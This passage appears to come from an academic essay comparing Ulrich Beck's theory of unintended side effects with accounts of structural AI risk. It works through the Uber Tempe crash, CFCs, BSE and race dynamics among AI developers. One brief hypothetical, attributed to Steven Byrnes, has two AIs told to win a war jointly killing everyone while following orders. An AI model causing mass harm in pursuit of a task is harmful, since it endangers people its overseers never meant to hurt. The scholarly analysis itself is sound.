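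Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind sort risks by the kind of remedy each requires. In effect, they count a harm as structural if changing one person or one system would not have prevented it. They leave structural risks out of their plan because a developer's engineers can do little about them and the remedy often requires new norms or institutions.

The two groups disagree less than they first seem to. Shah and colleagues let their categories overlap and don't add up shares, and Clarke and Whittlestone don't deny that there are problems no single developer can solve. But a yes-or-no test still has to work on real cases.

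### Applying the single-actor test

In Tempe, one change would have been enough to prevent the death, and there are several candidates. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Volvo's braking system would probably have prevented it. When Uber simulated the crash with its software from six months later, the car braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. On this literal reading, the woman's death was not a structural harm.

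A more conscientious operator would probably have saved the woman's life that evening, but the risk of such a death would have stayed about the same. Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe, and sooner or later another of them would have looked away at the wrong moment. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, even though it seldom checked the videos from inside the cars. The NTSB describes long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that nearly always works. Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether a change in one agent leaves the *level of risk* about the same, so their wording fits this case better than Shah and colleagues' does.

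The result of the test also depends on how large an "actor" can be. Uber's managers could have kept the second operator, checked the videos regularly and appointed a dedicated safety manager. If the whole company counts as one actor, then by this test the cause was again not structural. To show that the market was the cause, one would have to show that competition would have pushed another company in Uber's place into similar shortcuts. The evidence for this is weak. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) point out in *AI as Normal Technology* that Waymo, which was developing self-driving cars at the same time, reportedly had a strong safety culture.

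The test can also err in the other direction. If two people independently set fire to a house, and either fire would have destroyed it, stopping one of them would not have saved it, yet both acts are ordinary misuse. The requirement that structural harm arise from "multi-agent dynamics" presumably rules this case out, but then that requirement, rather than the test, is what distinguishes structural harm from misuse.

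Safety research on older technologies suggests that harm can also arise in organizations, a level between the individual and the market. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that organizations can drift toward failure without negligence or malice, even while completing every safety procedure. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) criticises the model of disasters as random failures that happen to coincide. Risk depends on how people have arranged the system, so the best defence is often to remove the hazard by design.

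Uber's switch to a single operator fits this description well. It gave the remaining operator more to do and removed the person who might have noticed when she looked away, which made a lapse both more likely and more dangerous. The cause lies within the organization, and competition with other companies isn't needed to explain it.

### What feedback loops add

The accounts so far describe how incentives act on people in a given situation. In *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, Kilian (2024) looks at how people's responses change the situation itself. Kilian draws on the study of complex systems, where a pattern is "emergent" if it arises from interactions among the parts and no part has it alone.

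Kilian sorts structural risks by what comes before the more immediate hazard. This may be an existing social pressure, such as a race that leads a company to release a model before testing it properly, or an AI system, such as a recommendation algorithm that shifts what people want to read. Kilian also includes harmful feedback loops, in which each response strengthens the pressure that produced it. Kilian admits that the scheme has a chicken-and-egg problem, since every interaction leads to further interactions.

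The competition between the United States and China is one of these loops. China's programme for merging civilian and military research increased American distrust. The United States then restricted China's access to advanced chips to hold it back. According to Kilian, these restrictions created a black market and pushed China to develop its own chips faster.

In this account, trust and power drive structural risk alongside incentives. In the nuclear calculation above, *p* represents trust. Two pairs of governments could have identical weapons and interests, yet one pair would wait while the other attacked because its governments trusted each other less. Power affects who can change the incentives. A government that depends on a few companies for its AI is in a weak position to regulate them.

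Kilian also describes a feedback loop in which nobody intends anything dangerous. Intelligence agencies have far more data than analysts can read, so they have good reason to let AI pick out patterns. Analysts then work on those patterns, and their results affect what the system selects next. Over time, everyone may end up looking at the same few things and missing others. The incentive explains why the agency adopts the tool, but the feedback between the analysts and the AI causes the narrowing. Here Kilian comes closer than the other writers to Beck and Lau, who expect a change in one institution to create problems for the next.

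The weakness of such accounts is that an arrow on a diagram doesn't show how strong an effect is. Suppose one country spends an extra 10 billion on AI, its rival responds with 5, and the first country responds with 2.5. If the pattern continues, the total never exceeds 20 billion. If each response is larger than the last, spending grows until something else stops it. Both cases are loops, but only the second is a runaway race. Kilian does not estimate these strengths, and proposes studying them through simulations and scenario exercises. Until someone has measured a particular loop, the term "emergent" is mostly useful for showing researchers where to look.

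### How strong are the pressures?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the pressure on AI developers as a market failure. Much of the harm from an unsafe release falls on people outside the company responsible. This externality gives the company too little reason to prevent the harm, and competition makes the problem worse.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trap from the developer's side. A company that slows down to restrict dangerous capabilities, or to protect its models against theft, falls behind its competitors, while most of the benefit goes to society. How much this lowers safety depends on factors such as the number of competitors, and a simple model of a race can quantify the effect.

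Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer the same questions over several rounds and see each other's anonymous ratings and reasons between rounds. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and organizations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

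"Competitive dynamics" in this study means a race between developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. Under business as usual, its average severity was 3.49 out of 5, tied for highest with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from it at 16.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 12.0% to 21.6%. With pragmatic mitigation, their estimate fell to about 7%.

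The risk from racing dropped sharply with mitigation, while five other risks, including power centralization and environmental harm, stayed above 10%. Saeri and colleagues warn that their design can't establish that racing is among the more fixable dangers, partly because a risk that starts high has more room to fall.

The second scenario assumes that governments and organizations make the effort. In a race, the hard part is getting anyone to make it, because whoever acts first is at a disadvantage. The experts' 7% estimate therefore applies to a world that has already solved much of the problem.

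The percentages are also opinions, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. Participants rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise, so 34 to 163 people rated each one, and specialists in a risk may worry about it more than others do. Earlier research found that such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The study is good evidence that many people who work on AI risk regard competition as one of its most serious sources, but weaker evidence of how often competition leads companies to cut back on safety, which it did not measure.

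### When competition rewards safety

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that races to the bottom on safety happen, as they did in American meatpacking, mining, steamboats, garment factories and early aviation. In each case, companies could make others bear the cost of poor safety, and customers and workers found it hard to judge the danger. The race ended once regulation made the companies bear that cost, through inspections, liability or labelling. Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason why AI should be an exception.

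Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety has been a competitive advantage in self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and leads on safety. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla faces lawsuits and scrutiny from regulators, and it isn't yet clear how much its approach will harm the company. They think the companies' safety records partly caused their commercial results.

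A comparison of four companies can't prove that, since they differed in many other ways. The market and the state did punish Uber, but only after the woman died. Arizona had required very little of companies that tested with a person in the car, and its governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after her death.

Narayanan and Kapoor offer social media as a contrasting case. TikTok pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms, companies arguably neglected safety, and regulators were slow. It is very hard to trace a social harm to an algorithm, whereas a car crash is easy to trace to the car. Narayanan and Kapoor call the research inconclusive and contested, while Kilian treats much of the damage as established.

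Their argument is therefore less of a rejection of structural risk than it sounds. They agree that companies cut back on safety when others bear the harm, but add that this stops when people can see the harm, trace it to a company and make the company pay. A company that expects all this has a selfish reason to be careful. Many of the harms that worry writers on structural risk fail at least one of these conditions. For example, if software that made submarines easier to find contributed to a nuclear war, nobody could make the firm behind it pay for the damage.

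Speed matters too, because regulators need time to act. Narayanan and Kapoor say that rapid adoption of AI for consequential tasks could make regulation fail, though they had seen none when they wrote. The AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes their expectation that advanced AI will spread slowly.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect less of a race between countries than the rhetoric suggests. A government that lets unsafe AI into its hospitals or power grid mostly hurts its own citizens, so it has a reason to be careful. They compare this with nuclear power, which never set off an arms race as nuclear weapons did. An article in Lawfare also questions the race metaphor, because AI has no finish line like the Moon landing and new capabilities spread quickly to rivals. Governments that believe a lead won't last have less reason to take great risks for it.

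The pressure may be strongest in military AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor leave out of their analysis. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, who thought the United States would turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from operating at machine speed. An official on the other side could say the same. Within a country, a legislature or a court can change the incentives for everyone at once, but there is no comparable authority over states, so they have to agree among themselves. They did so on ozone-destroying chemicals in the Montreal Protocol and, for a time, on missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

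## Comparing what the actors know: unforeseen, ignored or accepted harm

Beck (2006), in *Living in the world risk society*, uses CFCs, the coolants that the Montreal Protocol restricts, as an example of harm that nobody could have foreseen. By his account, CFCs had been around for about 45 years when the chemists Rowland and Molina suggested in 1974 that they destroy the ozone layer, and nobody could have known or even suspected their effect on the climate when they were invented.

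A company that sold CFCs in 1950 had no warning that they could damage the atmosphere, while one that sold them in 1980 did. Neither wanted the damage, so it was unintended in both cases. But a warning might have changed what the first company did, whereas the second had already been warned and still sold them.

### Merton's five sources

In 1936 the American sociologist Robert K. Merton asked why purposeful action so often has consequences that the actor did not anticipate. He was mainly interested in organized action, because organizations usually state their purpose, and an observer can compare the result with it. He named five sources of such consequences:

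- Ignorance. The actor lacks the knowledge to predict the result, and may not have time to acquire it.
- Error. The actor misjudges the situation, for instance by assuming that what worked last time will work again.
- The "imperious immediacy of interest". The actor wants the immediate result so badly that other consequences get no attention.
- Basic values. The actor feels bound to do something whatever follows from it.
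- Self-defeating prediction. A public forecast changes the behaviour it describes. Merton's example is Marx's forecast that workers would grow poorer, which helped workers to organize and so slowed the trend.

The inventors of CFCs are an example of ignorance. The third source of unintended harm is less innocent. A ministry that badly wants cheap food this winter may never ask what the fertilizer will do to the groundwater, although its own scientists could tell it. More research would not help much, because the ministry isn't using the knowledge it already has.

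Merton's list leaves out the actor who expects the harm and goes ahead anyway. That was reasonable in an article about *unanticipated* consequences, but it became a problem when sociologists began using another word for them.

### How "unintended" came to mean "unforeseen"

Every unanticipated consequence is also unintended, but people may fully expect an unintended consequence. For example, a doctor who prescribes a strong painkiller expects it to make some patients drowsy. The doctor does not want this but accepts it because the pain is worse.

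Merton himself helped blur the distinction between "unintended" and "unanticipated". In *Social Theory and Social Structure*, a widely cited book with later editions in 1957 and 1968, he used the two words as synonyms. He now wanted to explain customs by what they contribute to a society, and he called a contribution "latent" if the participants neither intended nor recognized it, which combined two separate conditions. Other sociologists also began to use the words interchangeably, and "unintended consequences" became the standard term. By 2013, a Google Scholar search returned about 110,000 results for it, compared with 15,100 for "unanticipated consequences".

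China's one-child policy shows why unintended harm should be distinguished from unforeseen harm. The government introduced the policy to slow population growth. Many families wanted a son, and some made sure that their only child was a boy. In 2010 there were 118 newborn boys for every 100 girls. The shortage of women was an unintended consequence, as scholars often say, but some of them also call it unanticipated. Susan Greenhalgh, who studied how Chinese officials made the policy, reported in *Just One Child* (2008) that they had seen the problem coming. They forbade scholars to study the sex ratio at birth, and they told rural officials to teach people that daughters were worth as much as sons.

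The families each wanted a son, and few can have been thinking about the national sex ratio. So the state foresaw the shortage, but most of the parents who brought it about probably did not. What "the actors" knew therefore depends on which actors are meant, and when.

### A ladder borrowed from law

A reader commenting on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* proposes a finer scale, taken from legal categories of guilt. The factory in the table is an invented example.

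| Step | What the actor wanted or knew | A factory pours waste into a river and people fall ill |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Wanted the harm | The owner wants to make the villagers ill |
| Oblique intent | Knew of the harm as a side effect | The owner wants cheap disposal and knows that people will fall ill |
| Recklessness | Knew there was a chance of harm | The owner knows that people may fall ill |
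| Negligence | Should have known there was a chance | The owner never had the waste tested, as a careful owner would have |
| Accident | Could not have been expected to know | No test of the time would have found the poison |

Intent differs from the other four steps in what the actor wants. Those four differ from one another only in what the actor knows or ought to know. Moral philosophers illustrate the boundary between intent and oblique intent with a standard pair of cases. One bomber pilot attacks a city to terrify its people, and another attacks an arms factory, expecting to kill just as many civilians. If all the civilians had left the day before, the first pilot's plan would have failed, but the second's would still have worked. The same test applies to any harm. The actor intended it only if the plan would have failed without it. The makers of CFCs would have sold as many refrigerators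 if the chemicals had not damaged the ozone layer, so they did not intend the damage, however much they knew about it.

The ladder is less useful for assigning blame, because it would put the doctor with the painkiller on the second step, next to the factory owner. Criminal law usually calls a risk reckless only if it was also unreasonable to take, and the comment leaves that condition out. The omission matters little when comparing two causal accounts, since that comparison depends only on what the actors knew.

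Krueger makes a related argument in *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*. Krueger thinks "misuse" is the wrong word for most of the danger from AI, because almost nobody wants to destroy the world. "Accident" is also wrong, in Krueger's view, because it suggests an unpredictable event, when the risk is obvious and people fail to take it seriously. In a reply, Steven Byrnes wanted a term for the case in which an AI kills everyone against the wishes of those who switched it on, and Krueger answered, "A known side-effect is not an accident."

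Several replies object that this isn't how people use the word. Byrnes notes that everyone calls Three Mile Island an accident, although the official commission assigned plenty of blame for it. Rohin Shah, later the first author of the Google DeepMind paper on AGI safety, says the same of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. He adds that "structural" sounds more like an excuse, since it suggests that no particular person or company was at fault. Krueger agrees that this is a good point, but worries that "accident" leads people to think developers only need to be more careful, when incentives push them to be less careful.

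Byrnes and Shah seem to be right about ordinary English. Krueger's argument still holds, though, because a choice between accident and misuse makes it easy to overlook people who foresee a harm and accept it. Byrnes ends up agreeing that the two categories work badly for AI. He imagines two countries that each tell an AI to win a war, and the two AIs together kill everyone while doing what their owners asked.

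Naming risks after states of mind also creates a practical problem. Rob Bensinger, another participant, expects that a researcher who hears about "recklessness risk" will notice that they don't feel reckless and conclude that the warning is meant for someone else.

A single event can also fall on several steps of the ladder. Before the Tempe crash, Uber had caught operators breaking its phone rule, so it knew they sometimes got distracted. That suggests at least recklessness on the ladder, whatever a court would say. The software's failure to allow for people crossing the street outside a crosswalk looks more like negligence, because anyone who has driven in a city has seen people do it.

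### The "latent side effect" as an excuse

Beck was suspicious of the word "unforeseen" long before people applied it to AI. In *Risk Society*, he describes how a hazard gains official recognition. At first people treat it as non-existent and give progress the benefit of the doubt. When the evidence gets too strong, they admit the hazard as a "latent side effect", a label Beck calls "a type of license". The label excuses the harm, since people can't prevent something they haven't seen.

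As people learn more about toxic emissions, industry and its experts change their excuse. They first describe the emissions as latent ("we didn't know") and later as unavoidable ("we had no choice"). Beck rejects both excuses because he thinks that research can eventually trace the emissions back to somebody's decision, and that the supposed constraints are also man-made. Shah takes the word "structural" to imply an excuse close to the second one. A company that blames competition for an unsafe product is saying that it had no choice, and it can use the vocabulary of structural risk to make that excuse.

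Beck rejects what he calls the "fairy tale of the unforeseeability of consequences" by distinguishing a technology's actual consequences from its possible ones. As technology grows more complex, its actual consequences become harder to calculate, but its possible ones become easier to estimate because whole branches of research now study side effects. A chemical company may truthfully say that it could not have predicted which river would be poisoned in which year, but it can no longer say that nobody had raised the possibility of poisoning a river. On the ladder, this moves many industrial harms from accident to negligence or recklessness.

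Some ignorance is real but has causes that people could remove. Beck blames specialization for much of it, because each specialist solves the problem at hand and the next problem turns up in somebody else's field. For example, chemical plants produce toxic waste, so people build a dump. The dump contaminates the groundwater, so they put additives in the drinking water. If the additives make people ill, doctors prescribe medicines, which have side effects of their own.

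Fear can have the same effect as specialization. If a pesticide is in everyone's food, admitting that its safety limit was wrong would be a political disaster for the authority that set it. The authority therefore has a motive not to examine the limit too closely, much like Merton's actor who wants the immediate result.

Sometimes the people who assess a risk lack knowledge that others have. Scott Lash and Brian Wynne give an example in their introduction to Beck's book. British farm workers complained that herbicides were making them ill, and the government asked an advisory committee made up largely of toxicologists. The committee consulted the laboratory literature and found no risk. When the workers came back with more cases, it dismissed them as anecdotes. Under further pressure, it added the condition that the herbicides were safe if people produced and used them correctly. The workers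 knew that this rarely happened. Instructions got lost, the right sprayers and protective clothing were often missing, and people sprayed in bad weather to get the job done. The committee did not foresee the harm, but it had twice heard from people who could describe it.

### Does a known side effect still count for Beck?

In Beck's theory, a harm usually still counts as a side effect after people know about it. In *Risk Society*, he writes of side effects that are "(no longer)" unseen, and says that societies fighting hunger were prepared to accept a few of them. In his 2008 Seoul lecture, he puts "unforeseen side effects" in quotation marks when he describes people who suffer from decisions that others made and profited from. He also continued to count climate change, his main example, among the side effects of industrial success, even though governments had been discussing it for years.

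Beck's 2006 lecture complicates this by distinguishing side effects from terrorism. In its abstract, he writes that terrorists deliberately exploit the vulnerability of modern society, replacing "the principle of chance and accident". An essay published by E-International Relations gives the same interpretation, in which intention replaces accident.

An oil company that knows what its product does to the climate fits neither description, because it isn't attacking anyone but its contribution to warming is hardly a matter of chance. If we ask the question about the two bomber pilots, the warming is a side effect, since the company would earn just as much if carbon dioxide were harmless. Beck's contrast therefore works if it is about what people want, but not if it is about what they know. Readers could easily think it is about knowledge because of the phrase "chance and accident".

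### Builders who issue the warning themselves

Some of the clearest warnings about AI come from people in charge of building it. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. They agreed that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. All three companies have since built much more capable systems.

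Such a statement is weak evidence of what its signatories privately believe, because a warning can also attract attention to a product or build support for rules that suit large companies. But if the catastrophe came, none of the signatories could defend themselves by saying that the possibility had never occurred to them.

They know there is a chance of harm, which is enough knowledge for recklessness on the ladder. They don't reach the next step because they don't regard the catastrophe as a known result of their work. This doesn't settle whether taking the chance is reasonable. A developer who believes that less careful rivals would build the same systems anyway will say that it is. Krueger would disagree, since he writes in his post that most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone in exchange for a large benefit to themselves.

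In other structural cases, the actors foresee much less. The railway planners of 1914 may not have considered how their timetables would limit a government's options in a crisis. The intelligence analysts in Kilian's feedback loop could fail for years to notice that their view was narrowing. A firm that improves the tracking of ships might not consider how this affects submarines and nuclear deterrence.

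### What finding out changes

The two accounts agree about the direct harm. Both exclude intended harm, and both include cases where the harm was accepted, ignored or unforeseen. Neither Beck's definition of a side effect nor Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition of structural risk mentions knowledge. If Beck's actors seem unsuspecting and the AI developers seem well informed, this is because Beck favors the example of the coolants and writers on AI favor the example of the race. Comparing the sellers of CFCs in 1980 with the railway planners of 1914 would give the opposite impression.

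Beck does tend to assume ignorance at the next step, when the harm reaches institutions. In his conversations with Willms, he describes side effects from several fields combining into a result that nobody intended, and that people might have tried to stop if they had suspected it. This fits the British agriculture ministry, whose officials would presumably have been more cautious if they had foreseen that BSE would lead to the ministry's abolition. But it fits the welfare state poorly, since its founders cared more about secure incomes than about family ties, and might well have gone ahead even if they had known that the security would loosen those ties. So even at this step, some cases involve ignorance, but the theory does not require it.

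The theories themselves do differ on what happens when people find out about a harm. In Beck's account, discovery is usually part of how a hazard changes institutions. Most modern hazards can't be seen or smelled, so somebody has to measure them and convince others before a market collapses or a minister resigns. Even an insurer has to learn of a danger before it can refuse to cover it. Beck even says that the social effect of a claim about risk does not depend on whether the claim is scientifically valid, and the German debate about phone masts is an example. In accounts of structural AI risk, the harm does not depend on discovery. If fear of a first strike leads to a nuclear war, the war kills people whether or not anybody had understood the danger beforehand.

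In Beck's account, therefore, publicity can start the institutional upheaval that interests him most, whereas in accounts of structural risk it helps only if it leads someone to change the incentives or makes the actors trust each other more. It can also do harm, since news that a rival is close to a breakthrough may speed up a race.

### Mistaking accepted harm for a surprise

The usual error in this area is to treat harm that people foresaw and tolerated as if it had surprised them. The error is convenient both for those who made the decision, who avoid an argument about whether it was right, and for the scholar who reveals the consequence, who appears to have discovered something. *Unintended by Design*, an article on how people talk about technology, argues that the phrase "unintended consequences" serves to dismiss ethical and political concerns.

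The Vietnam War is a well-documented case. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on the war as a government analyst, argued in *Papers on the War* (1972) that military and civilian advisers had told successive presidents in detail where their decisions were likely to lead. The presidents went ahead because the alternatives looked worse in the short run. Ellsberg therefore rejected the popular account in which the United States sank into the war through small steps, each expected to be the last one needed. Better forecasts would not have kept the country out of the war, since the presidents already had good ones.

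The error often appears when a writer establishes that nobody wanted a harm and, a few lines later, calls it "unexpected" or "unforeseen" without new evidence. The proposed remedy can be another clue. Suppose an article says that an app's effect on teenagers was an unintended consequence, and recommends that companies invest in foresight. This makes sense if the company did not know about the effect. If its own staff had reported the problem a year before, the company needs a reason to act on such reports, which more forecasting would not provide.

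It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that decision-makers foresaw a harm because somebody predicted it. Somebody has predicted almost every disaster, usually along with several that never happened, and the right prediction is easy to find afterward. A warning shows what a decision-maker knew only if it reached that person, or would have reached anyone who made ordinary inquiries, while there was still a decision to make. In Beck's account of CFCs, the earliest plausible date for such a warning is 1974. A historian would still have to find out when each manufacturer heard of the hypothesis and how good the evidence was by then.

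## Comparing what produces the harm: successful modernization or competitive incentives

Manufacturers first chose CFCs because ammonia, the earlier coolant, had too many unwanted effects on its immediate surroundings. CFCs hardly react with other substances, so they were a real improvement in safety, and by the standards of the time they counted as completely safe. Gill points out in *Reflexive Modernisierung und technisch-industriell erzeugte Umweltprobleme* that their low reactivity is also why their effects on the ozone layer stayed hidden for so long and could build up.

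Beck would start with that success, while an account based on incentives would start later, with the firms that kept selling CFCs after the 1974 warning because other people would bear most of the damage. Both descriptions are true, so we can't conclude from this case alone that they describe the same mechanism. Whether they do depends on what would have had to change for the damage to stop.

### Where do the side effects come from?

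The German sociologist Klaus Dörre objects that Beck has no theory of how industry produces ecological hazards. Beck starts with hazards that already exist and asks how they affect society. Dörre considers this a logical flaw, because there would be no side effects without industrial production and the social divisions it systematically creates. Böschen, Kratzer and May (2006) explain in *Die Renaissance des Nebenfolgentheorems in der Analyse moderner Gesellschaften*, the introduction to their volume on side effects, that if Dörre is right, side effects are themselves a result, and finding the root cause of the change from first to second modernity would require looking at how production developed.

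BSE explains why Britain abolished its agriculture ministry, which helps anyone designing a better one, but it doesn't explain why feed makers put cattle remains into cattle feed. A better ministry might have handled the disease well and still have faced another hazard a few years later.

Side effects can be causes even if Dörre's objection is right. Nearly every cause is also the result of something earlier, and BSE helped to end the ministry regardless of what had produced it. But Beck calls side effects the motor of social change, so he needs to explain what keeps producing them.

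Rustin argues that Beck treats modernization as a process with its own inner logic, when corporations seeking profit drive most of it through what he calls "the instrumental rationality of capital". In his account, they have extended markets into areas of life that used to resist them, including the family and the natural world, and have weakened the welfare states, trade unions and employment rights that stood in their way. He attributes most of the changes Beck describes in family, work and politics to markets. He complains that Beck criticizes scientific and technical thinking instead of the companies that pay for it, and hardly mentions the right to property.

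Some of the hazards fit this explanation badly. The Saxon smelters that poisoned the surrounding farms and forests belonged to the state. So did the reactor at Chernobyl, which Gill cites as an example of the dangers of large-scale industry in communist countries. Rustin could reply that the smelters still had to earn money and that Soviet managers had targets to meet. But then the cause is broader than capital, because externalities arise under both state and private ownership.

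Sabine Pfeiffer, in a chapter of the 2006 volume, replaces side effects with dialectical processes. As Böschen and colleagues summarize her argument, the logic by which an institution works also undermines it, unintentionally and unavoidably, until a different institution replaces it. She thinks that Beck's theory already contains such a dialectic, though an unacknowledged one, and that members of his circle have reduced it to pairs of opposites.

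Pfeiffer is closer to Beck than Dörre or Rustin is. Her hypothesis has much the same form as Beck and Lau's, which is that modern principles grow stronger and break modern institutions. But her version is hard to check. If the process is unavoidable, no intervention would have stopped it, and a critic looking back at a failed institution can nearly always find a contradiction in it. The British ministry's conflicting duties help explain why it was vulnerable, but it ended only after the disease.

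### One term for actions and for structures

The inconsistency that Böschen and colleagues find in the use of "side effect" comes from mixing actions with structures. When Beck's circle writes about new technological risks, a side effect is something that a structure produces, such as the way industry, science and law work together. But the word "unintended" comes from theories of action, since only people have intentions, and this meaning dominates when the same writers explain individualization. The editors list four things the term might refer to:

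- the results of what individuals or groups do
- machines and institutions that develop a dynamic of their own
- the division of society into specialized systems
- shared practices whose workings nobody is aware of

Beck tried to replace "side effect" with "reflexivity", which in the editors' view leaves the same questions open.

Whether a side effect results from an action or a structure matters because the remedies differ. A more careful feed maker could have prevented BSE if it resulted from an action. But if it resulted from a structure, such as a market for cheap protein under a ministry close to the food industry, another feed maker would probably have done the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe define structural risk by contrast with the choices of any single agent, so only Beck's structural side effects can share its mechanism, and he doesn't specify which ones those are.

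### Two replies on Beck's behalf

Defenders of Beck can answer that he does name the sources of side effects. Gill summarizes them as the consistent pursuit of modern aims: more knowledge, more law, more freedom, more industry, more trade and more paid work. As each of these grows, it begins to block itself or the others. Beck and Lau include the expansion of markets into areas that first modernity had shielded from them. Böschen and colleagues quote the theory's claim that global capitalism revolutionizes its own social foundations through the side effects of its innovations.

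Rustin's complaint that Beck is silent on capital is therefore too strong when applied to the whole theory. Dörre's objection still holds, because a list of sources doesn't explain why they do harm. For example, world trade can grow with clean ships or dirty ones. Explaining why a shipowner bought dirty ones requires knowing what each kind costs and who pays for the pollution.

The sociologist Boris Holzer, who has written with Beck, offers a different defence in the 2006 volume. He compares Beck with theorists of functional differentiation, who see modern society as a set of specialized systems, such as the economy, law and science, that each follow their own criteria. These systems damage one another and their surroundings. According to the editors' summary, such theorists are more or less resigned to this damage, as a problem that such a society can't solve. The theory of reflexive modernization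 is about how people perceive and respond to these external effects, and how the aims they form then change society.

On this reading, Beck doesn't need a theory of how hazards arise, as a historian of hospitals doesn't need a theory of viruses. This also fits Beck's own treatment of BSE, which sets aside the sick animals. The reading succeeds as an answer to Dörre, but it creates two problems. First, it makes people's deliberate aims one of the forces that change society, which fits poorly with a theory in which unintended effects drive change. Second, a theory about responses to harm doesn't explain how people's actions led to harm in the first place. If Holzer is right, Beck has no answer to the third question for the first-order damage, and the comparison with AI has to take one from elsewhere.

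### Can incentives supply what Beck lacks?

In an article meant to make Beck's theory more precise, Gill remarks that firms under strong competitive pressure understandably prefer quick profits to precautions. The losses that precautions would prevent are distant and uncertain, and the public may end up paying for them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes nearly the same market failure among AI developers.

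Incentives explain why the harm continues after the people in charge change, which the success of modernization can't explain. If the director of a chemical company had resigned in 1980 over the ozone layer, the next director would have had the same factory, customers and competitors, and still would not have had to pay for the damage to the atmosphere. Most people in that position would have kept selling CFCs. This explanation is at least a good part of the theory of production that Dörre found missing.

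Incentives also explain much of the BSE case. The feed makers saved money while others suffered much of the harm from the disease. The ministry had an industry to protect, but no rival ministry was threatening to overtake it. Competition is only one source of such incentives, and Beck's cases often involve others.

The nuclear family is a harder case. In Beck's account, a flexible labour market is one of the things that weaken it. For example, a married couple in Munich may both have good jobs when a company in Hamburg offers the wife a better one. She can turn it down, they can live apart during the week, or they can move and he can give up his job. Neither the company nor the couple wants to weaken marriage, and another couple in their place would face the same choice. So far, incentives explain the case well.

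Incentives explain less of the change over the whole century. Rustin reports other causes Beck gives for women's liberation from their old role: longer life expectancy, contraception and abortion, more equal education, and frequent divorce. Some of these work partly through incentives, since a woman with a degree has more to lose by staying at home. But they also changed what many women wanted and what they would put up with. Analyzing incentives usually means taking people's wants as given and working out what they will do. An economist could call the demand for equality a new incentive against the old kind of marriage, but then any reason for doing anything counts as an incentive, and the explanation can't be proved wrong.

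Competition explains even less of the feedback loop between individualized lives and flexible work, which doesn't depend on anyone's fear of falling behind a rival. In an arms race, each side's move makes it more dangerous for the other to hold back, whereas one couple's separation puts no such pressure on the neighbours to separate too.

The decline of the nuclear family as the norm is also only partly a harm. Beck describes individualization as both a danger and a liberation, and someone who can now afford to leave a violent marriage has gained a great deal. Accounts of structural AI risk explain how people end up with an outcome that hardly anyone wanted, but many people did want much of this change. Adding incentives can therefore repair Beck's explanation of hazards, but incentives can't support his whole theory of how one kind of society turns into another.

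### Where do the incentives come from?

Beck may in turn help explain where existing structures come from, which the incentive accounts mostly leave out. Zwetsloot and Dafoe do explain that new technology, such as better submarine tracking, can create incentives. But when they discuss how existing structures shape AI, they mostly take those structures as given. Their explanation of the Tempe crash, for instance, stops at the pressures on Uber's engineers.

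For many purposes, an explanation can stop at the incentives behind a harm. A town can lower its speed limit without studying the history of the car. The origin of an incentive matters more when the incentive keeps coming back. If a law removes one dangerous product and the same companies bring out another within a year, a regulator has to ask what keeps creating the incentive.

Beck and Lau would point to the spread of markets. They also quote at length Habermas's view that the capitalist economy has become so closely linked with organized science and technology that change sustains itself. Rustin would point to property and capital. These century-scale explanations may show why companies are racing to build AI at all, but not whether a particular company will cut its safety tests next spring. Both they and an explanation based on competitive incentives can be right, but they are still different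 accounts because they answer different questions.

### What each account would change

The two accounts differ more clearly in their remedies than in their descriptions. As Rustin presents them, Beck's remedies spread power to courts, the media, citizens' groups and critics inside the professions. Beck wants companies and experts to disclose more, and suggests a "medical parliament" to debate the ethics of new medical technologies. He also prefers to address causes rather than symptoms, for example by reducing demand for energy instead of finding new ways to generate it.

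Zwetsloot and Dafoe want to change people's incentives. Within a country, this means regulation and legal liability, and they think the biggest obstacle is usually that regulators lack money and competence. Between countries, it means shared norms, which are harder to establish. States have to define the problem in roughly the same way and agree on limits, and they need the technical means to monitor compliance and the political means to punish violations.

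Rustin, a socialist critic of Beck, doubts that scattered criticism can restrain capital. He writes that if the nation-state has become too weak to contain global companies, perhaps only cooperation between states, or some supranational state, can do so. This is nearly the same international remedy that two writers on AI governance propose, though Rustin would want it to restrain far more than one technology.

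The sharpest disagreement is over ordinary regulation. Richard Münch thinks the rise of the welfare state holds lessons for the ecological crisis. Beck and Lau reply that governments overcame nineteenth-century poverty with insurance and with bargaining between interests inside the nation-state, and that the present crisis consists in the failure of such means. Regulation and liability are tools of the same kind. If Beck and Lau are right, even a well-funded, well-staffed AI regulator will fail, because it relies on calculable risks, trusted science and national authority. On Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account, money and staff would help a lot, at least with problems inside one country.

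### The Montreal Protocol

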